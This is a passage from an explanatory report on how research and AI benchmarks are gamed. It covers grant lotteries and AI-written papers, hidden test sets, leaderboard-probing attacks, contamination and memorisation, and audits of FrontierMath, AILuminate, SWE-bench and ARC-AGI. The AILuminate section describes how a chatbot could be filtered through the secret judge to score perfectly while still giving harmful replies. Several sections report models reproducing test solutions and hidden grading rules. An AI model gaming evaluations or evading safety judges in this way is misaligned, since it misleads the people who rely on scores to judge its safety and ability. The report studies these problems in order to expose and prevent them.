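| Applications from Black or Black British researchers | 3% | 4% |
| Awards to Black or Black British researchers | 2% | 3% |
| Awards outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or to independent researchers | 85% | 87% |

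For Asian researchers, the share of awards was two points below the share of applications both before and after the lottery was introduced. Most of the change among winners therefore came from who applied, and the draw itself seems to have had less effect. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* gives figures for all non-white researchers after four rounds that suggest the draw had a bigger effect. Their share of applications rose from 25% to 35% and their share of awards from 19% to 34%, so the gap narrowed from six points to one. Although the draw is random, assessors still decide who enters it.

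The Academy also wanted to reduce the work of assessment. A pass-or-fail decision should be quicker than a ranking, but with 70% more applications, each one must take at least 41% less time to assess for the total workload to fall. The Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, says the burden on reviewers has fallen.

A lottery also gives applicants a new way to raise their chances, by entering repeatedly. With a 32% chance in each round, a proposal that always passed the threshold would win within three rounds about 69% of the time, even if resubmitted unchanged. From 2026–27, the British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027* bars unsuccessful applications from the next round.

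It is still unclear whether lotteries lead to better or worse research. The British Academy's grants last up to two years, so the first three years of its trial produced too few finished projects to compare. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028. Applicants seem willing to accept a lottery for some purposes. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for small, speculative grants since 2013. In a survey of its applicants, published in 2020, 63% of the 126 respondents supported this, but only 40% supported using a lottery for other grants.

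### When papers became cheap

All these arrangements depend on papers taking some time and thought to write. By 2026, people could use AI tools to produce papers on important open problems they did not understand. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reports that submissions to two other theory conferences rose by 50% and 66% in a year. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

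STOC responded with several experiments for 2027. No author may appear on more than five submissions. Authors give their names, and the organisers post every paper publicly, so that people will hesitate to submit unfinished work. Everyone involved may use AI. Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining it.

The STOC committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without limits, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list showed 1,665. There might have been more without the cap, but a cap of five papers per author restrains only the most prolific authors, and AI also allows far more people to write one or two papers each. Public posting evidently did not deter them either.

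The video is a more direct test of what the committee wants. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties, with a human author visible on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so authors have a strong reason to prepare. The video also favours confident speakers, and an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI model. Publishing the authors' names has a drawback too, given how reviewers treated the Nobel laureate's paper. The first decisions are due on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know which papers the rules helped or hurt. FOCS, the field's other leading conference, is still asking its community what to change, in a survey by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) that closes in January.

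Mathematicians are reconsidering how far proving a theorem shows ability. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends giving less weight to being first to prove a result, especially where AI can supply the argument with little work. Departments would give more credit for clear exposition, new questions and the upkeep of shared resources, and might ask job applicants for explanatory videos. Any single count would then matter less, but committees would have to compare many different kinds of contribution, and reviewers in earlier studies struggled to agree even when judging one kind.

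In the blog post *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026), a theoretical computer scientist and former department chair, doubts some of the evidence usually used to judge candidates. Authors now disclose how they used AI, but if departments judge candidates by these statements, people will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters were already as positive as their writers could make them without lying, and many now appear to be written by AI. As chair, Fortnow asked each candidate to submit a single paper, though he is not sure that someone always read it.

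He quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees should consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. Under the proposal, committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance in a "chalk talk" at the blackboard.

The limit removes the reward for a long list, but candidates can still gain by producing many papers and choosing the best. If each paper has a 10% chance of being outstanding, someone who writes three has a 27% chance of at least one, and someone who generates 30 has a 96% chance. The chalk talk is the better defence against this, because colleagues can ask why a step in the proof is necessary or what happens if an assumption fails. A candidate who only selected the paper from many will find such questions hard to answer.

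## Audits of hidden test sets in AI evaluation

AI developers can also test many versions of a model and report only the best score. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each able to answer 70% of questions of a certain kind. On a test of 500 such questions, luck typically moves a version's score by about 2 percentage points in either direction. If each version's luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 73% on average, but it would still score 70% on new questions. The gain is smaller in practice because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

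Contamination can raise a score much more. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that even if a developer removes exact copies of the questions from its training data, close variants can remain. These can come from teaching materials that discuss the questions or from practice exercises that resemble the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as the reason for abandoning a popular coding benchmark.

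Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without using its questions, by writing similar exercises, training the model on the expected answer format, or guessing what the grader rewards. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this "benchmaxxing" in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Teachers do something similar when they drill students on regular polygons for a test that never asks about irregular ones. However, practice on similar tasks can also teach the skill itself, so a higher score after such training may reflect real improvement.

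A held-out test set mainly protects against contamination. It is less effective against tuning, because developers usually know what kind of task to expect, and a model may still recognise that it is being tested. It also can't prevent a developer from picking the luckiest of several versions if the evaluator agrees to score them all.

### Who sees the questions

Evaluators differ in how much they withhold. In a typical competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, participants get the test questions and the host withholds only the answers. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but keeps its test private and publishes only examples that are not in the live test.

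If a developer has released a model's weights, an evaluator can run the model on their own computers, so the developer never receives the questions. Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so the evaluator has to send the developer every question. The developer doesn't get the answer key, but it could keep the questions, have experts answer them, and train its next model on the results. Evaluators can ask the developer to promise not to train on the questions, but they usually can't check whether it keeps that promise.

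One recent test limited what the developers could see. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff typed the problems into the developers' system and collected the answers. The developers did not see the problems or watch the system work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems. The problems still passed through software that the developers had built, so the test relied on the developers not looking at them.

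### How scores reveal a hidden test

Participants can learn about the answers to a hidden test from their scores, even if nobody leaks a question. If a leaderboard gives exact scores on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, a participant can change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After about 100 submissions they know every answer.

A participant can also raise their score by guessing at random. Suppose the participant submits 100 sets of random answers to the same test. Most score between 40 and 60. The participant keeps the 46 or so that score above 50, which average about 54, and combines them by choosing the most common answer to each question. The combined set will score about 72, because the kept sets match the true answers slightly more often than chance and a majority vote magnifies that advantage. The participant would still score about 50 on new questions,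 having learned nothing about the subject.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that gives away much less. (Moritz Hardt also co-wrote *Strategic Classification*.) Their algorithm remembers the best score it has reported to a participant and handles each new submission as follows:

1. It scores the submission on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the best reported score by more than a set margin, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and reports it as the new best.
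3. Otherwise it reports the old best score again.

With a margin of 1 point and a previous best score of 71, a submission that scores 71.6 gets the reply "71", and one that scores 72.3 gets "72". A participant who sees "71" can't tell whether the submission was slightly better than the last or much worse.

In the random-guess example with a margin of 5 points, the participant would see a new score only two or three times in 100 submissions, which is too few for a useful majority vote. The leaderboard would usually show about 60, the score of the luckiest single guess, instead of 72. This is still 10 points too high because the test is short. On a test of 4,000 questions, the luckiest of 100 guesses would score about 52.

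Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the reported score is very likely to stay close to the true performance of the participant's best submission so far. The error is at most a constant multiple of

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where n is the number of hidden answers and k the number of submissions. On a leaderboard that reports nearly exact scores, the random-guess attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n). With 4,000 answers, going from 100 submissions to 1,000 roughly triples √(k/n) but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 6%. The participant may choose each submission in the light of all earlier replies.

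The guarantee is loose, though. With 4,000 answers and 100 submissions, the formula gives an error bound of 15 percentage points before multiplying by the constant. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the worst-case error below a multiple of √(ln(k)/n), so a small test can't support many submissions however the host reports the scores.

The Ladder did better in experiments than its guarantee. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 hidden answers, scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error was no larger than the amount by which luck would inflate the best single guess. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. For these tests they used a version that sets its own margin by checking whether an improvement is larger than chance would explain. Only two of the top ten submissions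 changed places in the final ranking. Honest participants would therefore have lost little, but the contest had hardly any gaming for the Ladder to prevent.

The algorithm assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone has ten accounts, the host needs a test ten times as large. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each place in the ranking instead of to each team, which makes extra accounts useless but is stricter on everyone.

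### Private and public benchmarks compared

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of private and public tests in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. They chose 60 text benchmarks with usable leaderboards, drawing on 61 reports by major developers and a search of highly cited papers. Of the 60 benchmarks, 56 were public and 4 were private.

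They measured saturation from the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S is close to 1 when the gap between the highest and lowest of the top five scores is small compared with SE, the estimated uncertainty in that gap. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. SE was 3.4 points, so R, the gap divided by SE, was 0.30 and S was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test with 2,500 questions, the gap was 11.4 points and S was 0.22.

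Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of 0.7 or more. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, either in a direct comparison or after allowing for age, size and other features. They concluded that designers should not rely on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful.

The study's four private benchmarks are too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. If 50% of public benchmarks saturate and secrecy cut that rate to 25%, there would still be a 26% chance of finding at least two of the four saturated.

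The index also depends on a debatable choice to calculate uncertainty as if a test of n questions had only √n. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, and it makes MATH-500 count as a test of 22 questions. With all 500, its S would drop from 0.92 to about 0.14, which they would class as low saturation. When they checked this choice, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same one of their five categories. Their finding that larger tests saturate less also follows partly from the formula.

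Even a larger sample would leave two explanations. Developers may have learned what the private tests were like and tuned their models to them, so that secrecy did little, or the models may have become better at the tasks. Even a perfectly secret test of addition would saturate as soon as every leading model could add. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation can be good news, but their data do not separate the two explanations. Researchers can distinguish between them by giving models new questions of the same kind, much as Koretz and colleagues gave pupils a test for which nobody had prepared them.

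### Old questions and new ones

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new set commissioned to match it in style and difficulty. Some families of models did several points worse on the new problems. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so their high scores on GSM8K mostly reflected real ability, even though the questions had been public for years.

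Recent comparisons have found larger drops. Qin and colleagues repeated a test of coding agents, AI models that write and run software. The test takes 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE and changes a requirement or the starting code, for example by demanding lower-case file names. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity with the originals is one likely reason, but an unusual requirement can also make a task harder for any programmer, and the comparison included no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals.

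Other researchers look for signs that models have memorized test questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which three leading models were asked to fill in a hidden answer option. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on those from existing benchmarks. Their successes on the new questions can't have come from memory, so some of their successes on the older ones may also have been guesses.

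Qin and colleagues found more direct evidence in four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a misspelling of "example". The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question as wrong.

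| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when it gets no credit for problems it reproduced from memory. This adjustment exaggerates the effect of memorisation, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, but the figures imply that it solved about 86% of the problems it had not reproduced, compared with 92% of those it had. It may also have trained on the problems it did not reproduce, so only new questions could show how well it does arithmetic.

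Some models also appear to have learned grading rules that are hidden from them during a test. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. The grader checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention this. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, it included all four ranges. It listed at least one hidden rule in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the previous version of the model. These counts call for some caution because another AI model did the counting, and Kimi could have guessed some rules, such as singers' ranges, which are well known. But guessing is unlikely to explain such a large increase between versions. Terminal-Bench hides the rules only during the task, and its makers host the data and grading software online.

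Contamination may be less useful to a model than these cases suggest. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately added test problems to the training data of small models. The resulting advantage depended on how long the solutions were and how randomly the model chose words, and further training on fresh data reduced it. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models, which can memorise more but can also solve more problems without memorising them.

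### AILuminate's two sets of prompts

Safety tests also need protection, because a developer could teach a model to refuse the test's questions without making it safer in general. MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, designed AILuminate with this in mind. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that the test sends a chatbot prompts that invite harmful replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Half of the prompts imitate people who ask directly, and the rest imitate people who know a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

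Three suppliers wrote the prompts. MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 12,000 prompts and 1,000 per category. Developers can request the practice set, and anyone can read a tenth of it. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it for the published grades. It also holds reserve prompts that it can swap into the official set to look for signs that models have adapted to the old ones.

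Because the prompts were drawn at random, a model that has not trained on the practice set should do about equally well on both sets, and MLCommons can check whether it does. If the model gives unsafe replies to 2% of prompts, chance should rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.35 percentage points between the sets, though the true margin is somewhat wider because some prompts are variations on one another. A larger gap would suggest that the developer had trained on the practice set. The check would not detect a developer who tuned a model to the three suppliers' writing style, because that would improve its results on both sets and on the reserve prompts.

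MLCommons also keeps its judge secret. The judge is a group of AI models that decide together whether each reply breaks the published standard, and people check a small share of their decisions. A developer with the same judge could run it on every reply from its chatbot and block those the judge would mark as unsafe. The chatbot would then get a perfect grade while still giving harmful replies the judge misses.

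A chatbot is graded against a reference system, which is based on the two safest small models with openly available weights. If the reference gives unsafe replies to 2% of prompts, a chatbot with 1% or less gets "Very Good", one with between 1% and 3% gets "Good", and one with 6% or more gets "Poor". "Excellent" requires no more than 0.1%, which no system had reached when the benchmark came out. The reference will probably improve over time, so a chatbot that doesn't improve will get a lower grade.

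MLCommons tests some chatbots through their developers' servers, so those companies receive the official prompts, and it therefore uses rules as well as secrecy. Developers must not study the hazard categories and train a model to refuse those topics selectively. A company that advertises a grade must sell the same system that MLCommons tested, with the same safety filters. Companies must make periodic declarations, and even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. These rules cover tuning that a hidden test can't prevent, but MLCommons still has to detect violations. MLCommons also depends on the industry it grades, since companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included in the first results.

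### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

FrontierMath needs no judge because it asks only for answers that a computer can check. A contributor explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the answer to each of the hardest problems must be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, however abstract the question. Nobody can guess such a number, though a model might find it without being able to prove it correct.

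The best models solved about 2% of FrontierMath's problems when the benchmark came out in late 2024. Epoch later added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, to the 300 or so in Tiers 1 to 3. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), Epoch has published only 2 of the Tier 4 problems and tests models on the other 48, along with 290 private problems from the lower tiers.

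In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark developed by Epoch AI. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to much of it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that they had signed confidentiality agreements and that most believed only Epoch would use their problems. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with them.

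According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the questions and solutions for all but a holdout of 50. Epoch was still preparing the holdout when the dispute began in January 2025, so it had not been able to confirm the 25% score OpenAI reported. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quoted Epoch's lead mathematician saying it had not confirmed the score, and described the episode as the benchmark's collapse.

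Epoch defended itself by saying that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had supported the holdout. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* urged Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI also denied using the problems to guide o3's development.

A promise not to train on the test problems would not have been enough by itself. A contributor to the discussion in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that a company could still use the problems to compare its training methods and choose the version that scored best.

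Epoch can use the holdout to check whether OpenAI's access to the other problems gave its models an advantage, but it could detect only a large one. If a model solved about 25% of the problems, the gap between its scores on the 250 problems OpenAI could see and the 50 it could not would have to exceed roughly 13 percentage points to be clearly more than chance. The two sets would also have to be equally difficult for the gap to be evidence of an advantage.

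Epoch's own tests sometimes gave much lower results than OpenAI's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* cites a score of 32% for o3-mini from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch. The two gave the model different tools and prompts, which can change scores a great deal, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But it matters who runs a test, even when everyone uses the same questions.

Later results suggest that developers didn't need access to the problems to get a high score. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25% by September 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88% on Tier 4, according to Digital Applied (2026). Its developer, Anthropic, did not have the access that OpenAI had. This supports the view that much of the progress on hidden tests is real, but it can't settle what happened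 with o3.

### Errors that outsiders can't find

A secret test can contain mistakes that outsiders can't notice. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem is marked wrong, and its developer can't appeal without seeing the question. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath, after developers and journalists had cited scores from the original for about a year and a half. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

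Public tests have errors too, but more people can look for them. Researchers who audited Humanity's Last Exam revised 1,143 of its 2,500 questions and marked another 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version.

Defenders of secret tests can reply that an evaluator can correct its own test, as Epoch did. The errors may also matter less for comparing models than for judging how good they are. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. This is what one would expect if every model lost marks to the errors at about the same rate. But the errors mattered for judging how close AI had come to expert mathematicians, which is how many people used the scores.

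Evaluators can also publish a sample of a hidden test set. If the 12 public FrontierMath problems had been typical, a careful reader would have expected to find errors in about five of them, which would have been reason to doubt the rest. This works only if the sample is random, because an evaluator that chooses which problems to publish is likely to pick the ones it has checked most carefully.

MLCommons publishes its standard, its grading formula and a list of ways the benchmark could mislead people, with the safeguards it has and has not adopted. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains that the list grew out of problems that the makers of an earlier version found in their own work. Outsiders can use the list to criticise the design, but they can't measure how often the secret judge is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge's mistakes the largest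 source of error in the grades they have observed. The judge errs towards marking safe replies as unsafe, and they expect this to distort the grades less than the raw scores because the same judge also marks the reference system.

An expert could check the questions and the judge under a confidentiality agreement, much as European credit bureaus may have to show their trade secrets to a court. The expert would need to be independent of both the evaluator and the developers. Few people can solve the hardest problems in a test like FrontierMath, and some of those best qualified to check it may already work for the companies whose models it tests. Each extra reader also makes a leak more likely.

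## Audits of AI tests that are refreshed or replaced

An evaluator who can't keep questions secret for long can replace them. Some evaluators add new questions on a schedule, so that part of the test is always newer than the models taking it. Others leave a benchmark unchanged until it stops being useful, then move to a successor. The Arena leaderboard takes its questions from the public, who type whatever they like and vote for the better of two answers. All three methods rotate the questions, which makes memorised answers less useful, but developers can still raise their scores in ways that differ by method.

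### Scores before and after a training cut-off

A model's training cut-off is the date of the newest data it learned from. If a question first appeared after that date, the model can't have memorised it. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 programming problems for *LiveCodeBench* from contests on three websites between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded the date of each. They could then compare a model's results on problems from before and after its cut-off, or its release date if the developer hadn't published a cut-off.

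A base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had the largest drop, solving about 60% of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, one of the three sites, and almost none of those from September. GPT-4-Turbo, the Claude 3 models and several others showed no sharp drop on the same problems, so the September problems can't simply have been much harder. Every model's results were fairly stable on AtCoder, another of the sites, which suggests that DeepSeek's training data had included LeetCode problems in particular. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, fell from 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. Harder problems could explain part of that drop.

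Comparing dates can reveal memorised problems, but not practice on thousands of similar ones.

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to real software projects. Their program searches GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for reported faults that someone has already fixed. Each fault becomes a task in which a model must repair it so that the project's own tests pass. They compared 11 models' results on tasks from January 2025 with their results on tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%.

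They also compared the March and April tasks with SWE-bench Verified, an older public benchmark of the same kind. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 produced the most revealing results.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March version | 39.7% | 21.3% |

The new tasks may be harder, and some may be impossible, so the gap between the columns isn't evidence of contamination. But the March version gained 4.5 points on the old test and nothing on the new one. Koretz and Barron found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where scores rose much more on the state's test than on a test with no consequences. The new-task scores are uncertain enough to hide a real improvement of up to about three points, and DeepSeek may also have improved at the kind of project the old test uses.

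### Keeping scores comparable

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of about 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Many come from recent material, such as mathematics contests, news articles and research abstracts. The makers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and keep the newest sixth private for a month.

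The ranking of models barely changed over the first two updates, with correlations above 0.997 between successive editions. Such high correlations were to be expected, because most of the questions stayed the same. The first update added 90 questions to the original 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000. Average scores fell by about 1.2%, as one would expect if the makers replace easy questions with harder ones. They run all 40 to 50 listed models on the new questions, so scores within the current list can be compared fairly, but they aren't directly comparable with scores from last year's edition.

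At any time, about five-sixths of LiveBench is public. If a developer trained on all the public questions and gained 12 points on them, its overall score would rise by about 10. Comparing the model's scores on the public and private questions could reveal this, but only if the gap was large. With 833 public and 167 private questions, a model that scores around 60% would need a gap of roughly 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

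SWE-rebench uses only new tasks in each edition, and its scores are harder to compare over time. Its leaderboard page, SWE-rebench (2026), lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 37.9% in January 2026 and 58.5% in February. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was six points ahead of it in January and one point behind in February. Besides replacing the tasks, the operators had removed a limit of 80 steps per task, stopped showing models worked examples, and begun in some tasks to name the functions that the tests would call. The published scores don't show how much of the rise came from each change.

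The February edition had only 57 tasks. Choosing a different 57 would typically move a score of 60% by about 6 points, and 20 models and tools scored between 58% and 65.3%. The published margins of error are much smaller (0.66 points for the top model) because they cover only variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. The operators have since used larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports a set of 110 tasks for March, April and part of May.

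New tasks also age quickly. The operators mark a result as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks are older than the model. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, so the February tasks predate it.

LiveCodeBench's updates have stopped. According to systems-analysis.ru, its latest public collection in July 2026 still ended with problems from April 2025, so a model trained in 2026 could have seen every one. The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, and its *LiveCodeBench* (2026) shows a top score of 90.5%. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a regularly updated set of problems from harder contests, including the International Olympiad in Informatics.

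### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench Verified had no new questions after its release in August 2024. To create it, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and kept 500. All came from 12 public Python projects. Developers soon quoted the results in most major model launches. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

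At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model working only from the task descriptions would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

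Faulty tests also make memorised answers more useful. The tests for one task use a function called "get_annotation", which the task description doesn't mention. A correct solution that uses another name will fail, so a model that has memorised the project's real solution, and will therefore pass, has an advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled when the project had introduced a setting that the tests required.

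OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task, using up to 15 exchanges to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one solution exactly, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and solution, including line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts hadn't revealed too much.

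These examples prove that the models had seen some of the solutions, but they do not show how much this raised the models' scores. They also do not show that anyone cheated, since the solutions are part of widely used public software. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. When OpenAI had questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro, it had found fewer signs of memorization, and no model had reproduced a complete solution word for word.

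OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the withdrawal to July 2026. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* who had checked the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%.

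A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a test with so many broken tasks. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of all public tasks was that their tests check too little and accept incomplete work. About another 25% have other faults, mostly tests that are too strict or descriptions that omit something the tests require. The best model must have passed some of these, perhaps by guessing the missing requirement from the surrounding code or remembering the original solution. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a warning about evidence of memorisation to its own SWE-Bench Pro score.

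Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail, including the faults reviewers found, checks for leaks, and a second score that counts only the sound tasks. OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores. Ganhotra wants the same for tests that developers keep private. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding test without describing its contents.

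### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The makers of ARC-AGI have replaced their test with harder versions as AI models improved. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the original in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that a public competition that year raised the best score on the private puzzles from 33% to 55.5%.

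The second version kept the format but required solvers to combine rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3, at a medium setting, solved 53% of the first version and 3% of the second in May 2025. The paper treats scores below 5% as noise. This resembles the drop when the American school district changed its test, but it is weaker evidence of inflation. Koretz and colleagues could go back and give pupils the old test, whereas ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be harder for AI models, so a model that had never gamed the first version could have done just as badly on the second.

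By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the second version, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A rise like this can be real progress. ARC Prize tests leading models on puzzles it does not publish, and models made large gains on other hidden tests, including FrontierMath, in the same period. But developers can generate any number of similar puzzles for practice, so some of the rise may be specific to the format, and it is unclear from the scores alone how much.

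The third version changed the format to interactive games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes hundreds of new environments in which the player has to explore to discover both the rules and the goal, so practice with grid puzzles should help much less. ARC Prize reported that the best models scored under 1% when the games came out in March 2026, although people could solve all of them. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup. Astra's two scores differ because of the software around the model, which is a reason to compare models only under the same setup.

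The figures for March and November aren't strictly comparable either. Scores on the third version depend on how efficiently a model plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April the standard of comparison changed from the second-best human player on each level to the median one, who is easier to match. The maximum score on a level also rose, from 1 to 1.15 times the human standard. These changes probably account for only a small part of such a large rise.

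### Questions and votes from the public

On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each opponent. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 20 points above should win about 53%. Users supply new questions every day, so a developer can't memorise the test.

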